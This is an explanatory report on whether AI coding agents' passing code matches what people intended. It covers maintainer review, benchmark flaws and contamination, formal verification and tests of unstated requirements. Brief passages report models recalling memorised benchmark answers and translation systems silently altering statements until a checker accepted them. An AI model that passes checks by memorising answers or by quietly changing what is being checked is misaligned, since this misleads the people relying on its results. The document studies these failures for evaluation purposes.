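Even a much better test suite cannot show whether a project wants a piece of code. In open-source projects, that is decided by the *maintainers*, who review proposed changes and merge the ones they accept. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the results of the SWE-bench Verified tests.

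METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, written by five AI models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the newest. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. In the main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would have refused.

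Maintainers are a loose check. To measure how loose, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the three projects had really merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. They still judged the human patches to be about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the refusals were probably over finishing touches. METR therefore treated 68 percent as full marks:

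adjusted acceptance rate = model's acceptance rate ÷ human acceptance rate.

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50 percent. Test scores need no adjustment because the human patches all pass the automated tests.

Without this step, people could blame the agents for fussiness that human authors face too. But the step relies on only 47 patches, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. The model in the example would score 62 percent at the low end of that range and 42 percent at the high end. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

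After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and would have satisfied the maintainers on about 33 percent. METR summarizes the result as maintainers refusing roughly half of the patches that pass. The gap appeared in all three projects, and it was about as large when METR counted as a success any patch at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable.

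METR also found signs that the gap was widening, with maintainers' acceptance rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap was narrowing. A widely discussed post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, nevertheless concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year.

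METR's own breakdown counts against that conclusion. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge barely rose. But there was progress that a merge rate doesn't measure, since many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

### Why maintainers said no

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason for each rejection. *Core functionality* meant that the patch did not resolve the issue properly or had bugs. *Breaks other code* meant that it broke something elsewhere in the project. *Code quality* meant that it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

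A failure of core functionality can come from an implementation error that the tests missed, such as the unconverted password, or from the agent misunderstanding the issue. METR's categories don't separate these causes, so the study doesn't measure how often agents misread what people wanted. Experiments that withhold a requirement are better suited to measuring that.

Breaking neighbouring code is usually an implementation error, because that code worked before and has stopped working. Poor code quality is a different kind of problem. Suppose the agent's refund function recalculated the number of days since purchase when the shop already had a function for that. Customers would still get the right refunds, but a maintainer would object, because the next person to change how the shop counts days would have to find both places. The maintainer's standard may well be unwritten, but it concerns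 how programmers want the code built, so failing to meet it doesn't mean the agent has misunderstood what the software is for.

A refused merge is therefore poor evidence that errors have moved from the code to the intent behind it. Some refusals are instead evidence of ordinary bugs that a careful reader of the code could catch.

The agents had one attempt at each task and no chance to respond to comments, whereas the human developers had usually revised their patches before the projects first merged them. So METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. This is a fair defence of the agents, but writing the comments or better instructions would still take human attention.

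The study also covers only three projects, and its human patches changed about 17 lines on average. METR (2025) had tested agents on 18 much larger tasks and found that they often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. In the 2026 study, maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, and they reviewed the patches without their project's usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in September 2025.

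### How the benchmark wore out

Claude 4.5 Sonnet solves 70 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. The company's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent on September 1, 2026, and two other models above 96. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores have so little room to rise.

OpenAI had given up on the benchmark months earlier for different reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4 percent).

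Some of the benchmark's tests were too narrow. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests were too wide. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests also check for two more. Agents that followed the specification lost marks because of these errors in the benchmark.

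OpenAI's second reason was *contamination*, meaning that the models' training data had included the answers. The tasks come from public code that many companies train on. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 worked it out by recalling which version of Django had introduced it.

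The audit makes the 97 percent score look odd. A model with that score fails 15 of the 500 tasks, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Opus 5 might have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but for many of the other tasks it more likely remembered the published fixes. Either way, the last few points on this benchmark are a poor measure of how good an agent is at ordinary work.

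OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Most of the faults made tasks unfairly hard, but engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4 percent of the tasks was that their tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Yu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, where their stronger tests cut scores by an average of 16 points.

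METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but faulty tests could fail a valid patch. It checked 27 tasks and found only one where this had happened, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from tasks chosen because a model kept failing them.

### Newer agents and stricter graders

The closest equivalents to METR's study for 2026 models score patches against maintainers' standards written down in advance, instead of asking maintainers to review each patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer lists *blockers*, which are faults that would stop a merge, and less important quality criteria. A patch with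 any blocker scores zero.

One task was to write a function that prints every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the place where warnings currently go. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker.

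In June 2026 Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 percent on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. It had solved 88.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests. FrontierCode has harder tasks as well as stricter standards, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the standards. Cognition, which built FrontierCode, sells a coding agent and so profits from interest in the field. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a newer version has since replaced the one it describes.

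Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives a cleaner comparison because it reports two scores for the same attempts. A "basic" solve means the software behaves as requested. A "tasteful" solve must also satisfy a separate judge, which assesses whether the patch is minimal, well crafted and consistent with the rest of the code.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that fail on taste |
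|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 39% |
| Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 40% |

The gaps of about 23 points are close to METR's 24, though the match must be partly luck because the tasks and judges differ. Still, a year of rapid progress has not closed the gap between code that works and code a project would want. This benchmark does not test whether working maintainers would agree with its judge.

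### What happens to agents' code in real projects

Records of real pull requests cover far more code than any of these studies, but they are hard to use as a measure of error. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, various changes that had passed the automated checks. For a *refactor*, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI's version lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed without comment most of the pull requests they had marked as slop. The only reason some gave was that the code looked AI-generated.

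For such reasons, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues suspected that merge records alone are an unreliable guide to what agents can do. They tested this by examining 717 cases by hand in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). METR's decision not to tell its maintainers who wrote which code therefore seems wise, though some of them may have guessed.

Acceptance doesn't establish that a change is good either, and the evidence on merged code is mixed. In *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, Danjou reports on 153,000 merges by 160 teams that use Mergify, a tool for managing merges. AI-assisted changes broke the main codebase 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent for other changes. A broken main codebase normally means that the program no longer builds or its automated tests fail. Agents that run those checks repeatedly before handing over their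 work should do well on this measure.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code for longer, in 182 projects. Agents' code needed more *corrective* maintenance (repairs to faults) than human code and introduced more security weaknesses, though it did not need more maintenance overall. Teams choose which work to give to agents, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the agent. The two results are compatible, since a change can pass every automated check and still need repair months later. Projects that merged more code without review also had more trouble maintaining their agents' code.

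## Formal proof as the limiting case

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input, so formally verified software is a good place to look for the errors that would remain if the inner loop worked almost perfectly.

### Proving the refund function correct

Formal verification starts with a specification in logic. The shop's might contain three rules, which apply to every price *p*, number of days *d* and payment status:

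- If the status is "paid" and *d* ≤ 30, the refund is *p*.
- If the status is "paid" and *d* > 30, the refund is 0.9 × *p*.
- If the status is anything else, the refund is 0.

Writing the rules down this precisely exposes a gap. Taking 10 percent off $79.99 leaves $71.991, so a function that returns whole cents cannot satisfy the second rule. Someone has to decide how to round, which neither the original request nor the four tests covered.

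The next step is to write the program and prove that it follows the rules. The refund function can take three paths, one for each rule. For each path, the proof shows that if the conditions leading to it hold, the function returns the required result. These three short arguments cover all 110 million orders from the earlier example and any order outside that range. No such proof exists for the agent's first draft, because it takes the wrong path on day 30 and pays $72.

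Lean, a programming language that mathematicians also use for proofs, treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. A small trusted program called the *kernel* then mechanically checks that the expression has that type (*AIProver*, 2026). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model invents and the model has to try again. A kernel can have bugs, but according to a Lean (2026) presentation, disagreements between independently written kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

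Other verifiers hand the logical conditions to an automatic solver, so nobody has to write the proof. This is faster, but *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves the user with no recourse when the solver runs out of time.

### What the guarantee covers

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, state the guarantee exactly. Let *S* be the set of input–output pairs that the formal specification permits. If the verifier accepts program *P*, then

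for every valid input *x*, (*x*, *P*(*x*)) ∈ *S*.

The specification also determines which inputs count as valid, so the guarantee holds only relative to it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) notes that the guarantee also depends on the verifier, the compiler and other tools, and on the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on. Together with the specification, these make up the *trusted computing base*, the part of the system that the proof assumes to be correct.

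Because the shop's cancelled orders stay marked as paid, the first rule requires the second $80 refund, and the proof certifies it as correct. If a developer later changed the function to block a second refund, the verifier would reject the fix until somebody also changed the specification.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

Compilers are a precedent for trusting code that nobody reads. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, recall that when checking every machine instruction became impractical, engineers came to rely on methods such as standard test suites, proofs and random testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used random testing to check how well proof had worked.

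Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

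One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. It had three groups of bugs:

- Six bugs that produced wrong code were in the front end, which reads the C program, and which the developers had not verified. One affected a comparison that asks whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled program answered no.
- Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proofs held for the processor as described, but a real one could not run the result. The next tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers.
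- A handful of other errors made the compiler crash.

The researchers found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which rearranges programs to run faster, though they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code, even after about six years of processor time.

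This is close to a natural experiment, because the same random programs went through verified and unverified parts of one compiler, and through the corresponding parts of its competitors. But Csmith did not generate programs with text strings or decimal fractions, and it was designed to find bugs in the middle stage, so it could easily have missed bugs elsewhere. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. More verification could therefore remove at least some of the remaining errors.

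### Where bugs lay in verified distributed systems

Distributed systems are notoriously hard to get right because they spread work over several machines that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine fails. Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules the machines follow to reach agreement.

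They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disks | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could approve any program if the prover had crashed |

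The IronFleet specification bug resembles the double refund. The server recognised repeated requests, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch this off, the verifier still accepted the program. A payment service built on the altered version could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers did not consider the specification's omission a bug. They said they already knew about it and that their definition of correctness did not include the missing guarantee. They then added a comment explaining this, which suggests that two groups of experts read the same formal specification and expected different things from it.

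The bug in the build tool was potentially more serious because the tool could approve a program that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, and this second bug made the first likely to matter.

To see what the proofs had prevented, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four established systems without proofs. Twelve of the 555 sampled bugs, about 2 percent, were in protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the established systems do far more and have many more users. But the sample does show how narrow the proofs' target was, since 230 of the bugs were in storage and 160 in management tools.

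Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can break a proved property only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. This argument is strongest when different people write the code and the specification. If one language model writes both, matching mistakes become more likely.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

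Proof was once too laborious for most software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code that took experts years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the startup Theorem.

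The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library unusual inputs and check for failures. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them up to a chosen size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a formal model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Because they cover the compiled code, they don't directly cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor.

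OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a flaw in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

According to OpenNET, the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Nobody had to work out what each library was for, because Anthropic and Theorem chose the general goal that nothing should crash, and the tests supplied the details. That goal applies to almost every program, which is much of what made the project possible on such a scale.

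It also limits what the proofs establish. A refund function that always paid out $1 million could be proved never to crash, and so could the draft with the day-30 slip. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes *logic bugs* as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In a few cases the project proved more. For example, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard in which people had already written down what the program should do.

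Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The refund function could carry that label with a proof that it never crashes or with a proof of all three rules.

### Whether AI-written specifications mean what they should

Most software has no published specification like RFC 1950, so somebody has to turn an informal request into logic. If a language model does this, it may write a valid specification that doesn't match the request.

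Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the ways this can go wrong with a simple task. Given a sorted list of numbers, a program must return the first position at which some number appears, or −1 if it doesn't appear. They show four faulty specifications:

1. The first requires every number to be larger than the one before, so it rules out lists with repeats.
2. The second forgets to require a sorted list.
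3. The third does not allow the answer −1.
4. The fourth accepts any position that holds the number.

The fourth specification is the most dangerous. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A program that returned position 3 would be wrong, but it could still have a valid proof under this specification. The third specification is safer because a correct program would fail it, and somebody would notice.

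A specification is *faithful* if it accepts exactly what the informal description accepts. Agarwal and colleagues tested how often models write faithful specifications, using 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They converted each specification into a program that could judge particular inputs and outputs, then ran it on the official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8 percent of the problems, and the other leading models did so for between 51.1 and 57.8 percent. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Newer models probably score higher, but contest problems are also unusually favourable because their authors state the permitted inputs and required outputs in full, which few customers do.

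Ma and colleagues used more realistic tasks, building formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They tested each specification with automated checks. For example, the original buggy code had to fail verification, as did most copies of the correct code with a single operator changed. Using these specifications, the researchers found flaws in about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that had passed every hidden test.

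Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 percent of the issues unaided and 95.1 percent when it had a correct formal specification to verify against, a two-thirds reduction in failures. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than unaided. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour. Verification was available in both experiments, so the improvement must have come from having the right specification. This is some of the best evidence that knowing exactly what to build has become the harder part. However, the correct specifications drew on the developers' own fix and the hidden tests, so the 10-point gain partly reflects the benefit of an answer somebody had already worked out.

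Models write poor specifications when they are shown faulty code, and the code may make them worse. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models received a written requirement together with code that violated it. Only about a quarter of their attempts produced a correct specification. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the verification tool could read, but barely more that were correct. The same problem affects tests that a model writes from finished code, and it weakens the redundancy that protected the verified protocols.

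A formal model may also describe the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the protocol code in etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the paper that introduced the protocol. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

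Writing a specification can be worth the effort even if nobody ever relies on the proof. Boris Cherny had Claude formalise one of Anthropic's software packages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs were real but object to treating the exercise as evidence that no others remain.

### A false claim with a valid proof

Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they translate a statement into Lean. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tests whether AI translators preserve errors introduced into mathematical reasoning. One step stated that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.

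A translator called Kimina turned the step into a Lean theorem but specified that *x* was a natural number. The powers of 3 with natural exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. In logic, any claim about the members of an empty set is true, so Lean would accept a proof that 3^(*x*+2) is 51. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the original problem, in which *x* is about 1.46.

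Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*, because a false statement becomes a true one without anyone being told. All four specialised translators they tested did it often, and general-purpose models did it much less. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, roughly ten times the rate, so translation was less reliable on the steps where students needed the check. A common cause was that a student's slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, produced Lean code that would not compile. The system kept revising the code until it compiled, which corrected the slip.

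An agent in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) had a similar weakness. It translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations, but only 131 stated the intended theorem, so about a third of the accepted ones were wrong. One of these concerned groups of matrices, in which every matrix must have an inverse. Lean's mathematical library assigns the inverse 0 to a matrix that has none, so the translation admitted a "group" that contained only the zero matrix. Spotting this error requires knowing both group theory and the library's conventions.

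Lean can't do this part of the checking. *AIProver* uses the kernel only to check that the proof fits its theorem and contains no placeholders for missing steps, and leaves the other conditions to a separate judge. In *LeanSide* and *Beyond Compilation*, people decided whether a translation was faithful. A language model can serve as the judge, but when Agarwal and colleagues tried this with program specifications, the model missed 26 percent of the failures that their tests caught.

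Checking that a formal statement says what was intended is easy when the statement is short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem fits on one line: no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any *n* greater than 2. A mathematician who reads Lean can compare that line with the formal version and leave the 13 million lines of proof to Lean's kernel. Few software specifications are so short, and hardly any have had centuries of scrutiny.

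### How far errors moved

Proof removed the errors it targeted. Neither Yang's nor Fonseca's team found a mistake in the logic that the developers had proved correct, although both looked hard and found many in comparable software without proofs. Excluding CompCert's crashes, the two studies together found 24 bugs in verified systems: 17 in unverified code or its libraries, four in specifications or formal models, and three in the tools.

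Most of the remaining errors were thus at the edge of what the proof covered. A server that crashes when a request arrives in two pieces has an ordinary programming fault, which a careful reader of the shim layer could find. People who stop reading code because its core has a proof would miss most of these bugs.

The small number of specification errors doesn't show that such errors are rare, because both studies used methods that were good at finding faulty code but poorly suited to finding unwanted behaviour. Yang and colleagues compared compilers on programs whose meaning the C standard fixes, so they could not have discovered that programmers wanted something else from C. Fonseca and colleagues studied prototypes, which had no users relying on them in daily work who might have reported unwanted behaviour.

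The newer studies examine specifications directly, but they measure only whether the formal version matches a written description, a set of tests or an existing fix. Even a perfectly faithful translation of the refund request would leave out what the accounts department knew about cancelled orders.

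## How often code that passes misses unstated intent

Nobody can count all the requirements that people forget to write down, but researchers can delete some requirements from a complete request and check whether a model's code meets them anyway. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, did this with 49 small programming problems. Almost all of the code did what the shortened request asked, but more than half of it broke a deleted requirement.

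### Deleting requirements on purpose

The problems come from HumanEval+, a public collection of short Python exercises. For each one, the researchers wrote a full request and a shortened version that omitted some requirements. They turned the omitted requirements into up to three hidden tests. They also wrote one stated test, which code could pass by following the shortened request alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to every problem from the shortened request. For each problem, the *Intent Violation Rate* (IVR) is

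IVR = *n*(violating) ÷ *n*(stated passed),

where *n*(stated passed) is the number of solutions that pass the stated test and *n*(violating) is how many of those fail at least one hidden test. If all five solutions pass the stated test and two of them fail a hidden one, the rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. Solutions that fail the stated test don't count, because they have an ordinary bug. The overall rate is the average over all problems with at least one passing solution, which left 47 problems for Sonnet and 46 for GPT-4.1.

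| Model | Solutions passing the stated test | Intent Violation Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 54.5% | 40.4–68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 63.5% | 50.0–76.5% |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that either model is better. Faulty tests probably don't explain the high rates. The researchers corrected faults in 11 problems, including stated tests that gave away a hidden requirement, and a correct reference solution then passed every test.

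One shortened request is for "the unique elements in a list". The full version also specified ascending order. The stated test uses the list −2, 4, 4, 6, 6, which is already in order, so code that only removes duplicates passes. The hidden test uses −2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3, for which the correct output is −2, 0, 3, 5. Every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden test.

The researchers also deleted the ascending-order requirement from a request for the prime factors of a number. This time all ten solutions still met it. The standard method divides by 2 as often as possible, then by 3, and so on, so the factors of 15 come out as 3 and 5 even if the programmer never thinks about order. The solutions probably met the requirement because the models used this method, not because they were better at inferring what the developer wanted than in the first problem.

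### The same mistake every time

Sonnet's solutions broke a hidden requirement every time on 25 problems and never on 20. The other two problems had rates of 40 and 20 percent, so the overall rate is (25 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 47, or 54.5 percent. On about half the problems, Sonnet's usual approach didn't cover the requirement the researchers had deleted, and trying again made no difference, even at a setting that lets a model's answers vary. The overall rate therefore doesn't mean that Sonnet forgets an unstated requirement in about half its attempts at each problem.

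Trying another company's model would have helped very little, because GPT-4.1 also always broke a hidden requirement on all 25 problems where Sonnet always did. Agreement among different models, which Monperrus would require before a change is accepted, is therefore weak evidence that a request was complete.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three standard benchmarks. Models given a vague request frequently wrote several programs based on the same wrong reading, so variation between programs is a less reliable warning of vagueness than researchers often assume. This happened on 3 percent of the tasks in HumanEval, over 10 percent in MBPP and 32 percent in LiveCodeBench, all of which researchers had taken to be well specified. When Richter and Papadakis deliberately made the descriptions vaguer, the rate rose more than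 fivefold. If the online shop asked for its refund function five times, it would probably get five functions that pay out again on a cancelled order.

### Missing information or poor inference

The Intent Violation Rate depends heavily on which requirements the researchers delete. If they had removed only requirements like the order of prime factors, the rate would have been close to zero. But they also removed some that no programmer could have guessed from the shortened request. One shortened request is for a function that swaps capital and small letters. The full version also requires a string with no letters to come back reversed, so "1234" becomes "4321". Another is for a sorted list, and the full version requires ascending order if the sum of the first and last numbers is odd and descending order if it is even. Both models failed these problems every time.

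The models could not ask about missing details, as a programmer could have, because their instructions told them to return only the function, with no explanation. DevIntent therefore measures how much information the requests lacked more than how well the models infer what people want. It also does not estimate how often agents miss the intent in daily work, where people leave out what they forget or take for granted, and the existing code supplies some of what is missing. Developers' complaints in real sessions are a better guide to how often that happens.

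In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to tell whether a model inferred poorly or the request lacked information. Their system writes extra tests for code that has already passed a benchmark's official ones. When code fails a test of an unstated requirement, the researchers check whether other models met that requirement. If at least half of them usually did so without being told, a reader could evidently infer it, and the failure counts against the code. If most models skipped it, the researchers attribute the failure to the request. By this rule, most of DevIntent's violations would be attributed to the request. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too lenient, since models may share a misreading, or may skip something obvious because their instructions favour small changes.

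Commercial projects give a better idea of how much missing information matters. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. They chose jobs whose first request was incomplete and reconstructed the full requirements from the client's conversations with the freelancer. Two models attempted every task under three conditions: with the first request alone, with the first request and the chance to question a simulated client before coding, and with the complete requirements from the start.

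| Model | First request alone | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 of the 100 projects when it had only the first request, and 25 when it had complete requirements. On these projects, missing information caused far more failures than bad coding, which accounted for the failures that remained.

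The 6 percent figure understates how well the models guess missing requirements. A project passes only if it meets every requirement, and the missing details included how to start the program and what form its output should take. A program could therefore do what the client wanted and still fail because its output was in the wrong format. Luna met 37.5 percent of individual requirements when given only the first request and 93.2 percent when given the complete requirements.

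Sometimes an agent overlooks information that is available to it. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old business system to new technology. The agent carried over rules that the old source code stated as explicit checks, but missed several that depended on settings. For example, the old system blocked the deletion of certain codes listed in a variable that it loaded from the database at startup. An agent with access only to the source code might not have known which codes were listed, but the variable was there, and a careful reader would have asked what it was for.

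### When the requirement is written down

Missing information is probably only part of the problem, because Luna's 25 failures suggest that models can also do badly when the request is complete. Several studies have tested models on requirements that the request states outright.

In *CIFE*, Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025) gave 14 models 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven explicit constraints each. One task was to build a registration page that rejects passwords under 12 characters and scrambles the rest before storing them. The paper's sample answer runs, but it accepts any password and stores it as plain text.

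The study measures *partial* adherence, the average share of a task's constraints that the code satisfies, and *strict* adherence, the share of tasks on which the code satisfies all of them. Strong models scored over 90 percent on partial adherence but, according to the researchers' summary, only 39 to 66 percent on strict adherence. OpenAI's o3-mini did better, with 84 percent. Security and efficiency requirements were the hardest to satisfy.

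Much of the gap between the two scores comes from requiring a model to satisfy every constraint in a task. GPT-4o satisfied 92.4 percent of constraints on average. If its failures were independent, it would satisfy all seven constraints on about 58 percent of tasks (0.924⁷), and its actual strict score was 65.6 percent. So a model can be fairly reliable on each requirement and still break at least one on about a third of its tasks, and a longer specification gives it more chances to fail. The exact figures deserve less weight because the models are old and another model, GPT-4o-mini, generated many of the constraints and judged the answers.

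In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested whether extra requirements also make the rest of the code worse. They asked agents to build the server for a small blogging service, always from the same formal description of what it must do. Some versions of the task also imposed one to three structural constraints: a layered organisation for the code, a particular database, and a particular library for working with that database. The same 291 automated checks tested every server's behaviour.

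Eight combinations of model and agent passed more than half of these checks when they could organise the code as they liked. When they had to follow all three constraints, their average score fell by 30 percentage points, from about 78 percent. Dente and colleagues classified 194 failed runs by one model. Only 1 percent broke a structural constraint, while 71 percent had logic errors, such as database queries that returned the wrong records.

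Part of this decline may reflect a harder job. Requiring PostgreSQL led to a 19-point drop, more than any other constraint, and an agent with a free choice can avoid databases by keeping the articles in memory. The models also date from early 2026 or before. But the specification was about as clear as a specification can be, so the failures are implementation errors.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Yao and colleagues checked 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, from models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Of these, 34.4 percent violated a requirement that the task either stated or implied. The share was 7.6 percent on the familiar SWE-bench Verified and 43.5 percent on DeepSWE, which has longer, newly written tasks.

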